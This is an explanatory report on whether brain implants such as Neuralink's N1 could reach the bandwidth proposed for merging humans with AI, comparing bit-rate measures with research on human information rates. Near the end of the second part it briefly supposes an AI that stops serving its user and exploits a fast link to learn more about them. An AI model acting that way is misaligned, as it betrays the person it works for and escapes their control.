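# Could minimally invasive brain interfaces reach the bandwidth proposed for merging humans with AI?

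## The three implant routes and three meanings of bandwidth

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity to control a device, stimulates the brain to convey information, or does both. Most work on implanted BCIs has a medical aim, and people with paralysis have used them to type, to speak through a computer and to move a prosthetic limb. Neuralink, the company Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, also has the larger aim of merging, which means coupling a human brain to AI so closely that the two work as one system. The case for merging depends largely on bandwidth, the rate at which brain and computer exchange information. According to the reasoning described in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026), the brain is fast, the hands and mouth are slow, and an implant that bypassed them would let far more information through. How much more depends on what an electrode can pick up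 from the places where a doctor can put it. It also depends on what "bandwidth" means, since engineers and companies use the word for quantities that differ by a factor of millions.

### Spikes, fields and the three routes

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, communicate through spikes, which are electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. A spike's voltage fades within a fraction of a millimetre, so an electrode has to sit very close to a neuron to pick its spikes out of the background. Slower currents flow wherever neurons pass signals to one another, and across thousands of neurons these add up to a field signal that an electrode can record from farther away. But the field signal reflects the combined activity of a patch of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and nobody can work out from it what each neuron did.

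One electrode can record both spikes and the field signal if it is close enough to neurons. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* (Pandarinath et al., 2017) recorded from the motor cortex of three people through arrays of 96 electrodes. The researchers sampled each channel (one electrode signal that the implant can record at the same time as the others) 30,000 times a second, then split it with digital filters. In the high frequencies, software checked every millisecond whether the voltage had fallen below a threshold of −50 to −95 microvolts and counted each crossing as a spike. The field signal was the power between 150 and 450 Hz. The decoder, the algorithm that turns recordings into commands, used both signals for one participant and only spikes for the other two.

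There are three main ways to bring electrodes within range:

- Penetrating electrodes are needles or threads that a surgeon or a robot inserts into the cortex through an opening in the skull, where they pick up the spikes of single neurons as well as the field around them.
- Surface electrodes (ECoG, short for electrocorticography) are contacts on a film that a surgeon lays on the brain through an opening or slit in the skull, and they record the summed activity of many neurons.
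- Endovascular electrodes are contacts on a stent or fine probe that a doctor guides through a catheter into a blood vessel of the brain, and they record summed activity through the vessel wall.

Developers of all three routes call them "minimally invasive" but mean different things by it. The endovascular route best fits the description because it leaves both the skull and the brain tissue intact. The best-known endovascular device, Synchron's Stentrode, carries 16 electrodes and travels through the jugular vein to a vessel near the motor cortex, according to the website Live in the Future. Surface electrodes require an opening in the skull but leave the cortex intact. *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Sen, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes surface arrays as not penetrating the cortex and endovascular arrays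 as reaching the motor cortex without a craniotomy (the removal of a piece of skull).

Penetrating electrodes go through the skull and into the brain tissue, and they count as minimally invasive only because the openings are small and the filaments thin. Neuralink's N1 implant is about the size of a US quarter (Fortune, 2024) and has over 1,000 electrodes spread over dozens of filaments, each thinner than a human hair. A dedicated surgical robot places the filaments. The wound is much smaller than older brain surgery would suggest, but the filaments still injure the cortex, which the other two routes exist largely to avoid.

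### Raw data, decodable information and choices

The raw data rate, by far the largest of the three quantities, is the number of digital bits per second that an implant's converters produce. It equals the number of channels times the samples per second times the bits per sample. None of these factors depends on whether the signal means anything, so an electrode in dead tissue adds as much to the raw data rate as one beside a busy neuron. The rate per channel also varies with the kind of signal. Sen and colleagues cite a surface array with 5,376 channels that needed about 100 Mbit/s, or some 19,000 bits per second per channel. The N1 produces about 200,000 bits per second per channel, because spikes are so short that the converters have to sample fast to catch them.

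"Bit" has a second sense, and the other two quantities depend on it. In information theory, a bit is the halving of uncertainty. If a person may answer yes or no, and both are equally likely, the answer cuts two possibilities to one and so carries one bit. A choice among eight equally likely options carries three bits, because it takes three halvings to get from eight to one. In general, a choice among N equally likely options carries log2(N) bits. When some options are more likely than others, the average is lower because the choice is easier to guess. For example, the letter after a "q" in English carries almost no information because it is almost always "u".

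Decodable information is the amount of information about a stimulus, movement or word that an algorithm can extract from the recording, in bits per second. Paradromics, a company that makes penetrating arrays, has measured it in sheep. The preprint *SONIC* describes how researchers played the animals rapid sequences of pure tones, recorded from the auditory cortex, and used a neural network to identify each tone from the activity. The network used data from 421 channels, recorded 10 to 60 milliseconds after each tone began. A poster by Paradromics (2026) reports 204 bits/s for one sheep and 232 bits/s for another.

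*SONIC* compares this rate with the lower rate of linguistic information in human speech. The comparison is fair as a measure of the electrodes but misleading as a measure of communication, because the sheep communicated nothing. The experimenters chose the tones, the ear delivered them to the cortex, and the decoder identified them from the recorded signals. The result shows that the array can carry at least 200 bits/s of information out of a small piece of brain, but not whether an animal or a person could produce intended messages at that rate.

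The last quantity, the user information rate, is the number of bits per second of intended choices that a person conveys through the interface. Jiang uses speech to explain why this rate can fall well below what a decoder extracts. A word may be active in the language areas because someone is about to say it, but also because they are reading it, imagining it, or deciding against saying it. A decoder may identify the word in all of these cases, but the word belongs in the conversation only in the first. The person therefore has to select or confirm it before anyone can treat it as something they meant to say.

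Software can also widen the gap between what a decoder delivers and what appears on the screen. Thompson, Blain-Moraes and Huggins (2013), in *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication*, therefore recommended measuring performance both where the decoder turns brain signals into a command and after further software turns commands into meaning. If a word-completion program finishes a long word after three letters, text appears faster, but the person has still chosen only three letters and accepted a suggestion. Pandarinath and colleagues left word prediction out of their tests for this reason. This matters a good deal for merging, because when an AI writes a page from a one-line request, the user has chosen few of the bits in that page.

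### The achieved bit rate

For cursor control, the usual measure of the user information rate is the achieved bit rate, which Neuralink reports as BPS. The person faces a grid of N targets, one lights up, and they try to select it; then another lights up at random. The score is

B = log2(N − 1) × (correct − incorrect selections) / time

with a floor of zero. Pandarinath and colleagues write the middle term as S − 2E, where S counts all selections and E the errors, which is the same thing. Subtracting errors makes the measure conservative. On a keyboard a wrong letter costs the person a further selection to delete it, so each mistake cancels one success. The N − 1 has a similar origin: it sets one target aside as the delete key.

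On a 30 × 30 grid, which has 900 targets, each net correct selection is worth log2(899), or about 9.8 bits. Someone who makes 1.20 correct and 0.05 incorrect selections a second has a net rate of 1.15, and 1.15 × 9.8 gives about 11.3 bits/s. This is close to the record of 11.32 bits/s that Antipov (2026) reported in October 2026 in *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила*. The 30 × 30 grid is only an example. Neuralink's *Play Webgrid*, a public version of the company's test, shows a 35 × 35 grid, and its score also depends on the number of click types. On that grid, with a single click type, about 1.10 net selections a second would give the same result.

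The score depends on the test as well as the implant. One of Pandarinath and colleagues' participants, a man with a spinal cord injury, averaged 3.7 bits/s on a 6 × 6 grid and 4.2 on a 9 × 9 grid. Dividing by the bits per selection gives about 43 net selections a minute on the smaller grid and about 39 on the larger one, so he was slower on the larger grid but scored higher because each selection counted for more bits. The test's rules can also cap the score. In the monkey experiments in *Single-trial dynamics of motor cortex and their applications to brain-machine interfaces* (Kao et al., 2015), the animal had to hold the cursor on one of 36 targets for 450 milliseconds, and a 200-millisecond pause followed each selection. That allows about 1.5 selections a second, or just under 8 bits/s, however good the electrodes are.

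The score is also limited because the computer picks the target. It measures how fast a person can hit what lights up, but someone composing a sentence also has to decide what to say. Comparisons with speech or typing tend to overlook this difference.

### From the N1's electrodes to a cursor

The three quantities differ widely in Neuralink's N1. According to the company's public challenge to programmers, the implant has 1,024 electrodes, each sampled 20,000 times a second at 10 bits per sample, which produces about 200 Mbit/s of raw data. The implant can send only about 1 Mbit/s by radio because transmitting each bit uses energy. Neuralink asked for software that could compress the data losslessly by a factor of 200, and supplied an hour of recordings from a monkey's motor cortex for practice. Zip compressed those recordings by a factor of 2.2.

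Better compression is unlikely to close that gap. Sen and colleagues put the limit of lossless compression for such recordings below about tenfold, because much of the digitised signal is background noise, which has no pattern to compress. The implant therefore has to discard most of the data before transmitting. It could, for example, send one bit per channel every millisecond, 1 for a spike and 0 for none, which would total just over 1 Mbit/s for 1,024 channels. This would lose the shape of each spike and the slower field signal, but a cursor decoder can work without them.

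The decoder then reduces the stream again, to a horizontal speed, a vertical speed and a click for the cursor. It estimates these many times a second from all the channels together, but most of the estimates only steer the cursor toward a target the person has already chosen. The result is about one selection a second, or about 11 bits/s. The radio carries nearly 100,000 times as much, and the electrodes about 18 million times as much.

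Part of a thousandfold rise in the raw data rate could come from finer sampling or more bits per sample, which raise the figure without recording any more neurons. New electrodes in fresh tissue would help more, because they would give the decoder a cleaner estimate of where the person wants the cursor to go, and errors would fall. But in the example above, removing every error raises the score only from 11.3 to about 12.3 bits/s. Cleaner control would also allow quicker movements and smaller targets, which would probably add more. However, the bits per selection grow only with the logarithm of the number of targets, so doubling them would mean enlarging the grid from 900 targets to about 800,000. A thousandfold rise in the score on the original grid would take about 1,150 correct selections a second, and at that rate the electrodes would hardly be the constraint. Jiang expects the same pattern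 in general, with real early gains from better signals and then a growing dependence on how quickly a person can form and confirm the next choice.

Neuralink's first patient offers some evidence that a user's bit rate can rise without more working electrodes. Musk said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Elon Musk* that only about 10 to 15% of the patient's electrodes were working when the patient doubled the previous world record. That would be some 100 to 150 electrodes. *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, on the fan site ElonX, puts the patient's best rate at about 10 bits/s. The man who reached 4.2 bits/s in the tests by Pandarinath and colleagues had two arrays with 192 channels in total. The comparison is rough because the tests differed and Musk's percentage was offhand. Still, the rate more than doubled with what looks like no more working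 electrodes, so the improvement must have come mostly from the decoder, the task and the person.

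## What proponents claim and what rate merging would need

A rate of 10 bits/s was a large gain for Neuralink's first patient, who cannot use his hands. Merging with AI would presumably need a higher rate, but its proponents have said little about how much higher.

### Musk and Neuralink

Neuralink launched publicly in April 2017. According to Contrary Research, its mission was to treat neurological disorders and, in the long term, to enhance human cognition. Musk has tied that long-term aim to AI. In an interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that humans had become much smarter than other primates and pushed them into small habitats and zoos, and that the same could happen to people. He described Neuralink's long-term aspiration as "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence". In July 2020 he tweeted "If you can't beat em, join em" and called it the Neuralink mission statement, according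 to Stanford's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse*.

Neuralink's 2019 white paper, *An Integrated Brain-Machine Interface Platform With Thousands of Channels*, is about hardware. The company summarises it as first steps toward a "scalable high-bandwidth" interface, but doesn't specify that bandwidth in bits per second.

Musk set out the argument at more length on the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2024. He said that a person communicates at less than one bit per second, averaged over a whole day, while an AI could communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second. He argued that even a friendly AI would therefore get bored waiting for people to produce a few words, and that dealing with them would be "like talking to a tree".

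In the same interview, Musk made the forecasts that people now quote most often. Asked what improvements to expect in the coming years, he said that Neuralink would exceed the world record by orders of magnitude and start getting to "I don't know, 100 bits per second, thousand", without giving a date for either figure. He then guessed that "maybe" in five years "we might be at a megabit" (a million bits per second by August 2029). When Fridman asked whether some number would change human experience, Musk replied that 10,000 bits/s would certainly be far faster than any human can communicate now. That compares the rate with ordinary speech and typing, but he did not say whether it would be enough for merging, or why.

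Musk repeated the argument to the Chinese broadcaster CCTV in September 2026. According to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a news item from a Chinese business daily, he said that any technology that speeds up human communication would improve the alignment between people and machines. He also put peak human bandwidth at about 100 bits/s, which differs from his earlier figure. If the new figure is right, an implant that reached 100 bits/s, as he had forecast, would only match people at their best.

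DJ Seo, Neuralink's co-founder and president, took up the same theme in a talk at AI Ascent in 2026. The venture capital firm Sequoia held the event on 20 April for more than 150 founders and researchers, according to its *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). Neuralink describes the talk as covering what it takes to build a bridge between the brain and AI, but the description gives no data rate.

### Altman and Merge Labs

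Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion in *The Merge* (2017), though his argument hardly involves bandwidth. He argued that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so it would be better for humans and AI to form one team whose members care about each other's well-being. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He thought it had already begun, arguing that phones direct what people do and search engines determine what they think. He wrote that it could go further through electrodes in the brain, or that people could simply become very close friends with a chatbot.

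Merging through a chatbot needs no implant and no more bandwidth than a keyboard offers. The essay therefore gives some support to the goal of merging but almost none to the claim that merging needs a fast link. Other writers use "merge" more literally. In *The Merge*, a LIFE cover story about Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, Vance describes Arbaugh as having AI fused into his brain. But the implant gives Arbaugh control of a cursor, which he can use to open the same chat window as anyone else.

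Altman later co-founded Merge Labs, in a personal capacity, with a group that includes the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its investment in January 2026, in what Bloomberg described as a $252 million seed round. Merge Labs wants to make a device that is much less invasive than present implants and to raise bandwidth and brain coverage "by orders of magnitude", as quoted in Gend's *OpenAI's Investment in Merge Labs Enhances Human Potential*. Progress toward that increase can't be checked without a starting point and a definition of bandwidth.

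OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) likewise promises "much higher bandwidth" without giving a figure. It also describes AI software that would interpret a person's intent and work reliably with limited and noisy signals. If such software works well, a very fast link is less necessary, because the person has to send less information.

### A scale of target rates

None of these statements derives the rate that merging would need. Musk's numbers are forecasts of what implants might do, and the other statements give no numbers. Sympathetic outsiders don't derive the rate either. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, for example, argues that people will probably need an accelerated fusion with machines to keep their grasp on the world, but it doesn't establish what rate that fusion would require.

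A derivation of the required rate would have to start from what the person does in the merged system. If the person makes decisions, the rate is the number of decisions per second times the bits in each. Someone who chose twice a second among 1,000 equally likely options would need about 20 bits/s, at about 10 bits a choice. Filling a megabit-per-second link would take about 100,000 such decisions every second. The person might instead send something richer than decisions, such as images or half-formed ideas, but a proponent would then have to explain what it is, how many bits it takes, and why the AI needs it at that speed.

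Without a derived target, the best available benchmarks are rates that match a familiar human ability or come from Musk's forecasts. The table compares each with Neuralink's October 2026 record of 11.32 bits/s. The last column converts the rates into speech, assuming that ordinary speech at 150 words a minute carries 40 bits/s, or 16 bits per word.

| Target | Rate (bits/s) | Multiple of the 2026 record | Equivalent in spoken words per second |
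|---|---|---|---|
| Parity with a hand-held mouse | about 10 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Parity with speech | about 40 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Musk's forecast, first step | 100 | 9 | 6 |
| Musk's forecast, second step | 1,000 | 88 | about 60 |
| Musk's five-year guess | 1,000,000 | about 88,000 | about 60,000 |

Neuralink has reached the first of these. Jin (2026), in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*, reported the October result as a cursor speed above that of able-bodied people. The figure for speech comes from the Moonshots Podcast (2025), in an episode with Max Hodak, Neuralink's first president. The step from mouse to speech is less exact than it looks in the table, because the achieved bit rate comes from hitting targets on a grid, whereas an estimate for speech depends on how predictable the language is. The factor of four between them is a reasonable but rough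 guide to the size of the gap.

Targets above the rate of speech don't correspond to anything people do. At 1,000 bits/s a person would produce about 60 words a second, and at a megabit per second, a long novel in under three seconds. To get from the 2026 record to a megabit per second by August 2029, Neuralink would have to double the rate roughly every two months.

Another goal is to record a million neurons at once. In 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme to build an implant that could communicate with up to that many. The table omits this goal because it doesn't specify how much information the person conveys. At one bit per neuron every millisecond, a million neurons would produce a gigabit per second, but the person might still be choosing targets at 11 bits/s. Recording that many neurons could greatly improve decoding and would be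 useful to anyone trying to understand the brain, but a company could achieve it without bringing a merge any closer.

### Is the gap really bits against terabits?

Musk compares a user information rate for people with something close to a raw data rate for computers, since a terabit link carries everything that machines send each other, including much that no one would call a message. People also handle far more raw data than they express. Paradromics cites an estimate by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024) that the human senses take in about a billion bits per second, while behaviour puts out about 10. On raw data alone, a terabit link is about a thousand times faster than the senses, whereas Musk's figures of 100 bits per second for people and a trillion for computers give a ratio of ten billion.

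Text allows a fairer comparison, since both people and AI models produce it. Commercial models vary considerably in speed, but tens of words a second is ordinary. A model that writes 75 words a second is 30 times as fast as a person speaking and produces about 1,200 bits/s on the measure used in the table. Musk's second step would therefore nearly match the writing speed of one such model, but only if the person could think of 60 words a second to send.

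Models also work in teams, which quickly widens the gap. A hundred agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) writing at that speed would together produce about 120,000 bits/s, and a little over 800 would produce a megabit per second. An operator can add agents by renting more computers, but nobody can add a second stream of thought to a person. Agents might also exchange their internal states directly instead of text, which would widen the gap further. A link with a fixed rate would therefore not let a person match the output of machines for long, because that output grows as new data centres are built.

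Musk reasons that people average less than one bit per second over a day, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) in that time. This treats a token as one bit, though most words carry several. At 40 bits per second, a person conveys 86,400 bits in 36 minutes of talking, and plenty of people talk for longer than that. The average is certainly low, but that is because people sleep, listen, work in silence and often have nothing to say, not because speech is slow. Someone who can speak at 40 bits per second but averages one is silent for more than 97% of the day, and would leave a faster channel idle for even longer.

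### The thinking that a link cannot speed up

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the main objection in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, before Neuralink existed. He argued that healthy people already have a fast connection into the brain, because the retina sends nearly 10 million bits per second to a visual system that is very good at extracting meaning from them. People are limited by how well they interpret data, so receiving more would do little to speed up thinking and learning unless the neural machinery that interprets it also improved. Since that machinery is most of the brain, the upgrade would amount to a prosthesis for the whole brain, or in other words, artificial general intelligence. Engineers who could build that would not need to implant it.

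A remark by Musk in the Fridman interview fits this objection rather well. He said he usually listens to recordings at 1.5 times normal speed, and at twice normal speed if he is paying attention. A player can easily run at ten times normal speed, so his practical limit seems to lie somewhere in hearing and understanding. Musk also accepted that people who communicated through implants at very high rates would need listeners with implants, since others could not absorb the signals fast enough. The listener's implant would deliver the signals but would not by itself make anyone understand them faster.

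The same point applies to output, and a little arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Let f be the fraction of a person's working time that goes on getting words or commands out. If an implant makes that part k times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. However large k becomes, the gain cannot exceed 1/(1 − f). Suppose someone spends 30 seconds reading an AI's report, 25 seconds deciding what to do about it and 5 seconds saying so. Then f is one twelfth, and an infinitely fast output link would cut the minute to 55 seconds, a gain of about 9%. To become 30 times faster overall, and so match the model in the earlier example, a person would have to be spending about 97% of the time on transmission.

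For some people, f is close to one. A person with paralysis who picks out a sentence letter by letter may know the whole sentence before choosing the first letter, so a better implant can help them a great deal. The medical results are real, but they come from people in this position and provide little evidence of what the same device would do for someone who can already talk and type.

Zheng and Meister's estimate raises a similar doubt, because if people act at only about 10 bits/s, a voice interface may serve them as well as a surgical implant. Paradromics, which does not sell voice interfaces or promote the idea of keeping pace with AI, has replied that 10 bits/s does not capture everything that matters about being human, and that even a simple sentence requires coordinating more than 100 muscles. In *AI is Not the Bottleneck in BCI*, written for Paradromics, Angle accepts that human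 cognition and behaviour put out only 10 to 50 bits/s, and bases the case for high-data-rate implants on the richness of sensory experience and on full control of a body. This is a good argument for recording from many neurons to restore speech or movement. But it leaves most of the objection to merging unanswered, because the muscles carry out a message that the speaker has already chosen.

Musk himself came close to making this objection in an October 2026 interview with his biographer, Walter Isaacson. According to the Chinese summary in 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he said human control would be unworkable once machines think and improve far faster than biology permits. He proposed building AI that seeks the truth and is curious about the universe, so that it would value human civilisation as something worth studying. That safeguard would have to work whether or not anyone has an implant.

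### What a faster link might still do

Proponents can answer that keeping pace means directing much faster systems, not thinking as fast as they do, just as a manager can direct a hundred people without writing as much as all of them together. A faster link would then help people give instructions. A 300-word request takes two minutes to speak and would take about 5 seconds to send at 1,000 bits/s, if the person had already composed it. That saving is useful when requests are frequent and the AI answers at once. If the AI works for an hour on the request, the faster link saves about 3% of the total time.

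Supervision gains less from higher bandwidth, since approving or stopping a plan takes one bit and choosing among 1,000 plans takes about 10, or roughly a second at the 2026 record rate. The harder part is knowing which plan to approve. Clear reports, or a second AI that checks the first, might help an overseer more than a faster way to say yes or no. Shorter delays could help in fast tasks, and Musk predicted in 2024 that an implant user would beat a professional video gamer within a year or two because of quicker reactions, according to Fortune. But reaction time is separate from bandwidth, since a link could react very quickly and still carry only one bit.

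Another reply is that shared context lets people communicate more with fewer words. Musk told Fridman that a meme works like compressed data, because the listener already has the idea in mind and a few added words convey far more than they would to a stranger. An AI with information about a person's projects, habits and tastes could likewise do much more with a short instruction. This is true, but it reduces the need for bandwidth, since the more context the AI has, the fewer bits the person has to send. An implant could also record signals of doubt, surprise or attention that the person never puts into words, which might improve the AI's guesses about its user. But these signals would add only to the decodable information, and an AI that acted on them might act on a thought the person would have rejected. Musk also granted that having to compress may be healthy, because it makes people pick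 out what matters most, and he expected them to become "far more verbose" with a higher data rate.

His most ambitious reply is that AI could serve as an added layer of the mind. In his picture, the limbic system, a set of older brain structures involved in emotion and drives, creates wants such as food and sex, and the much smarter cortex works largely to satisfy them. Phones and computers already form a "tertiary layer" on top of these two. In a benign future, AI would belong to that layer and try to satisfy the limbic system, with humans as its "source of will". Humans would then not have to keep pace with the AI, just as the limbic system does not have to follow the cortex's reasoning.

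The picture is coherent and probably gives the best account of what merging could mean for a mind that stays slow. But it needs far less bandwidth than Musk forecasts, because expressing a want takes much less information than satisfying it, and people already direct the tertiary layer with their thumbs. It also requires the AI to keep serving its user, which the link does not ensure. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body, and neither survives without the other. An AI in a data centre does not depend on its user in this way, so its loyalty would depend on how its developers had trained it and who controlled it. A megabit connection would give the user more control over the system, but it would just as readily reveal more about the user to a disloyal one.

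## How fast people take in and give out information

A faster link helps only if people can produce or understand information fast enough to use it. Psychologists began measuring these abilities in bits per second in the early 1950s, soon after Claude Shannon founded information theory. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, *Neuron*, 2024) compiles such measurements from most of a century and estimates that people act at only about 10 bits/s, with similar rates in almost every task. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would still communicate at about 10 bits/s with an implant.

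### Turning behaviour into bits

Zheng and Meister start from how uncertain an observer is about what a person will do in the next second. If the person may take any of several actions a, with probabilities p(a), the uncertainty is the entropy

H = −Σ p(a) log2 p(a)

which equals log2(N) when N actions are equally likely. The difficulty is that the result depends on how finely the observer looks. Someone who recorded finger positions to the nearest micron would get an enormous figure, most of it tremor. Zheng and Meister therefore use tasks with a clear standard of success and count only the differences that affect it. When a typist copies a manuscript, a different key is a different action, but the same key struck a millisecond later is not.

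Typing shows how much the count depends on predictability. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or 2 a second, and at 5 characters a word that makes 10 keystrokes a second. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each keystroke would carry log2(27), or about 4.8 bits, and the typist would produce 48 bits/s. But English is easy to guess. Shannon estimated in 1951 that a character carries only about one bit for a reader who knows the text before it, so the sum becomes

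2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Expert typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random letters. Most people also type far fewer than 120 words a minute. According to The New York Times (2024), the 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish typing study averaged 51 words a minute, which is little more than 4 bits/s.

The table gives other results from Zheng and Meister's survey.

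| Activity | What they count | Rate (bits/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes, one bit each | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lit lamp | A choice among up to 10 lamps, divided by reaction time | about 5 |
| Moving the forearm rapidly between targets | The difficulty of each movement, divided by its duration | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | One of about 2^65 arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
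| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | One of about 2^226 orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 characters a second, one bit each | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects at a glance | Typically two of 1,000 nameable objects in half a second | 30–50 |

In his 1952 lamp experiment, Hick found that reaction time rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* explains that this implies people gain information at a constant rate, however many options they face. This helps to show why bits per second is a sensible measure.

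Blindfolded speedcubing is the most relevant example for implants because it separates perception from movement. The competitor studies the cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. The record holder in Zheng and Meister's example spent 5.5 seconds looking and about 7.3 seconds turning. If slow hands were the main constraint, the turning should have taken far longer than the looking. Having to memorize the cube probably doesn't explain the slow inspection, because the card contestants had to remember their pack for five minutes and still took in information faster.

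Zheng and Meister attribute the low rates to the brain handling decisions one at a time. The eyes and ears process thousands of signals in parallel, but a guest at a party follows one conversation, and even chess grandmasters consider one line of moves after another. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can make a simple decision, while the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and control, has about a billion neurons. Zheng and Meister found no convincing explanation of what the rest do, or of which scarce resource forces people to work serially.

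The results in the table also span a factor of ten, a wider spread than the headline figure suggests. Some of the agreement comes from shared assumptions. The typing and reading estimates both assume one bit per character, and Zheng and Meister also assume one bit for each action of a professional StarCraft player, without measuring how predictable those actions are. At 1,000 actions a minute, that gives about 17 bits/s. They put top Tetris players at about 7 bits/s, but their own inputs (36 possible placements, and three to four pieces a second) give 16 to 21 bits/s. The reading estimate may instead be too high. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) quotes a figure of 238 words a minute for adults reading non-fiction, which is only about 20 bits/s at one bit per character.

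The estimated rate is even lower for cognitive control alone, the process that selects what the mind attends to. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) puts it at 3 to 4 bits/s, based on the drop in accuracy when the researchers varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how long people saw them. The evidence therefore fits "tens of bits per second at most" better than a universal constant of 10 bits/s.

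### A billion bits in, ten bits out

Zheng and Meister contrast this with the flow into the senses, which they estimate from the cones, the cells in the eye that provide daylight vision. A cone's voltage ranges over about 100 millivolts with about 1 millivolt of noise, and it can change about 20 times a second. Information theory gives the capacity of such a channel as roughly

20 × log2(100²) ≈ 270 bits/s

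The 6 million cones in one eye have a capacity of about 1.6 gigabits per second. Rounding that to 1 gigabit per second and dividing by 10 bits per second gives 100 million, which Zheng and Meister call the sifting number.

That ratio depends on where one measures. Zheng and Meister themselves estimate that the million nerve fibres leaving the eye carry at most about 100 megabits per second, because the retina has already compressed the image. Xie and Alanwar cite a lower figure of about 10 megabits per second, which other researchers scaled up from recordings of guinea pig retinas. The original ratio also compares what the cones could carry under ideal conditions with what people actually do. But even the lowest of these estimates gives a ratio of a million to one, which fits Bostrom's point that the brain already has a fast input.

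### Why speech can carry 39 bits/s or 13

Speech is missing from the table because researchers have measured it in two different ways. Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages in 2019 and found that all of them transmit about 39 bits/s. They multiplied the information in a syllable by the number of syllables per second, according to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*. Depending on the language, a syllable carries between 5 bits (a choice among 32 options) and 8 bits (a choice among 256). People speak more slowly in languages whose syllables carry more information, so the product hardly changes. *Professional or Amateur?* gives the average speed as about 6 syllables a second, which at 39 bits/s implies about 6.5 bits per syllable.

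Zheng and Meister estimate that an English narrator conveys about 13 bits/s, a third of the 39 bits/s figure, based on 160 words a minute, 5 characters a word and one bit a character. The higher figure mainly reflects redundancy in language, much of which it still counts as information. A listener who has followed the sentence can use context to guess a good part of what comes next.

Researchers can use language models to measure how much context helps predict words. In *From "um" to "yeah"*, Bergey and DeDeo (2024) used one to estimate the probability p of each word in transcripts of ordinary English conversations, given the preceding 128 tokens, or more than half a minute of talk. The information in a word is −log2(p) bits. "Protein" is fairly rare and would normally carry many bits, but it carries few after "people need to eat more fish, which provides healthy". The conversations averaged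 4.04 bits per word and 13.2 bits/s, and more than a tenth of the words carried less than half a bit.

This agrees with Zheng and Meister's figure for narration, although people in conversation spoke faster than the narrator and put less information into each word. Bergey and DeDeo stress that their result is an average for casual talk and not a ceiling, and a technical lecture may well carry more. Neither 39 nor 13 bits per second includes what tone of voice conveys about emotion or the speaker's identity.

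The bit rate an implant needs to convey speech depends on how well its software can predict what the person will say. A decoder that has to recover syllables with little context needs about 39 bits/s from the brain. One that predicts conversation as well as Bergey and DeDeo's model needs about 13 bits/s. By that count, Neuralink's 2026 record is close to the rate of speech, though it was set by hitting lit targets, which is much easier than composing sentences. The lower count also makes Musk's larger forecasts look stranger, because at 4 bits a word, 1,000 bits/s would be about 250 words every second.

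### Movement below awareness

The main published criticism of Zheng and Meister is that they leave out the unconscious control of movement. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski made this criticism in a 2025 comment in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, they accept that the limit appears to hold for deliberate cognition but deny that it holds for this unconscious control, which engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and, in their view, carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei had already told The New York Times that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He called Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

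*Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More* (2011) also argues that experiments with targets underestimate what the motor system can do, because they measure how well people conform to constraints set by someone else. For example, a dancer's free movements would score nothing in these experiments.

Paradromics has tried to estimate how much information the body can give out. It counts 14 major joint groups, allows each only 10 positions and samples them 10 times a second, which gives 14 × log2(10) × 10, or about 465 bits/s. This assumes every joint can jump to any position each tenth of a second, independently of the others. Real joints move smoothly and together, so their positions are partly predictable, like the letters in English, and the true figure for this crude description of posture must be lower. But people control many joints far more finely than in ten steps, which would raise it. The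 calculation therefore does not establish how much information human movement carries. Paradromics itself sees the result as a problem for the idea that implants would free a fast mind from a slow body, since the body seems able to do more than the mind can direct; people cannot, for example, write a different sentence with each hand while speaking a third.

Zheng and Meister answer an objection about unconscious processing, but mainly for perception. They grant that the brain might absorb a great deal without awareness, but they know of no convincing example. For instance, kittens raised among vertical stripes develop a changed visual cortex, but learning that edges lie within a 40-degree range instead of the full 180 takes only log2(180/40), or about 2 bits. This does not address Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's point about movement. The better reply is that, under Zheng and Meister's definition,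 an ankle correction does not count if it leaves the task's outcome unchanged.

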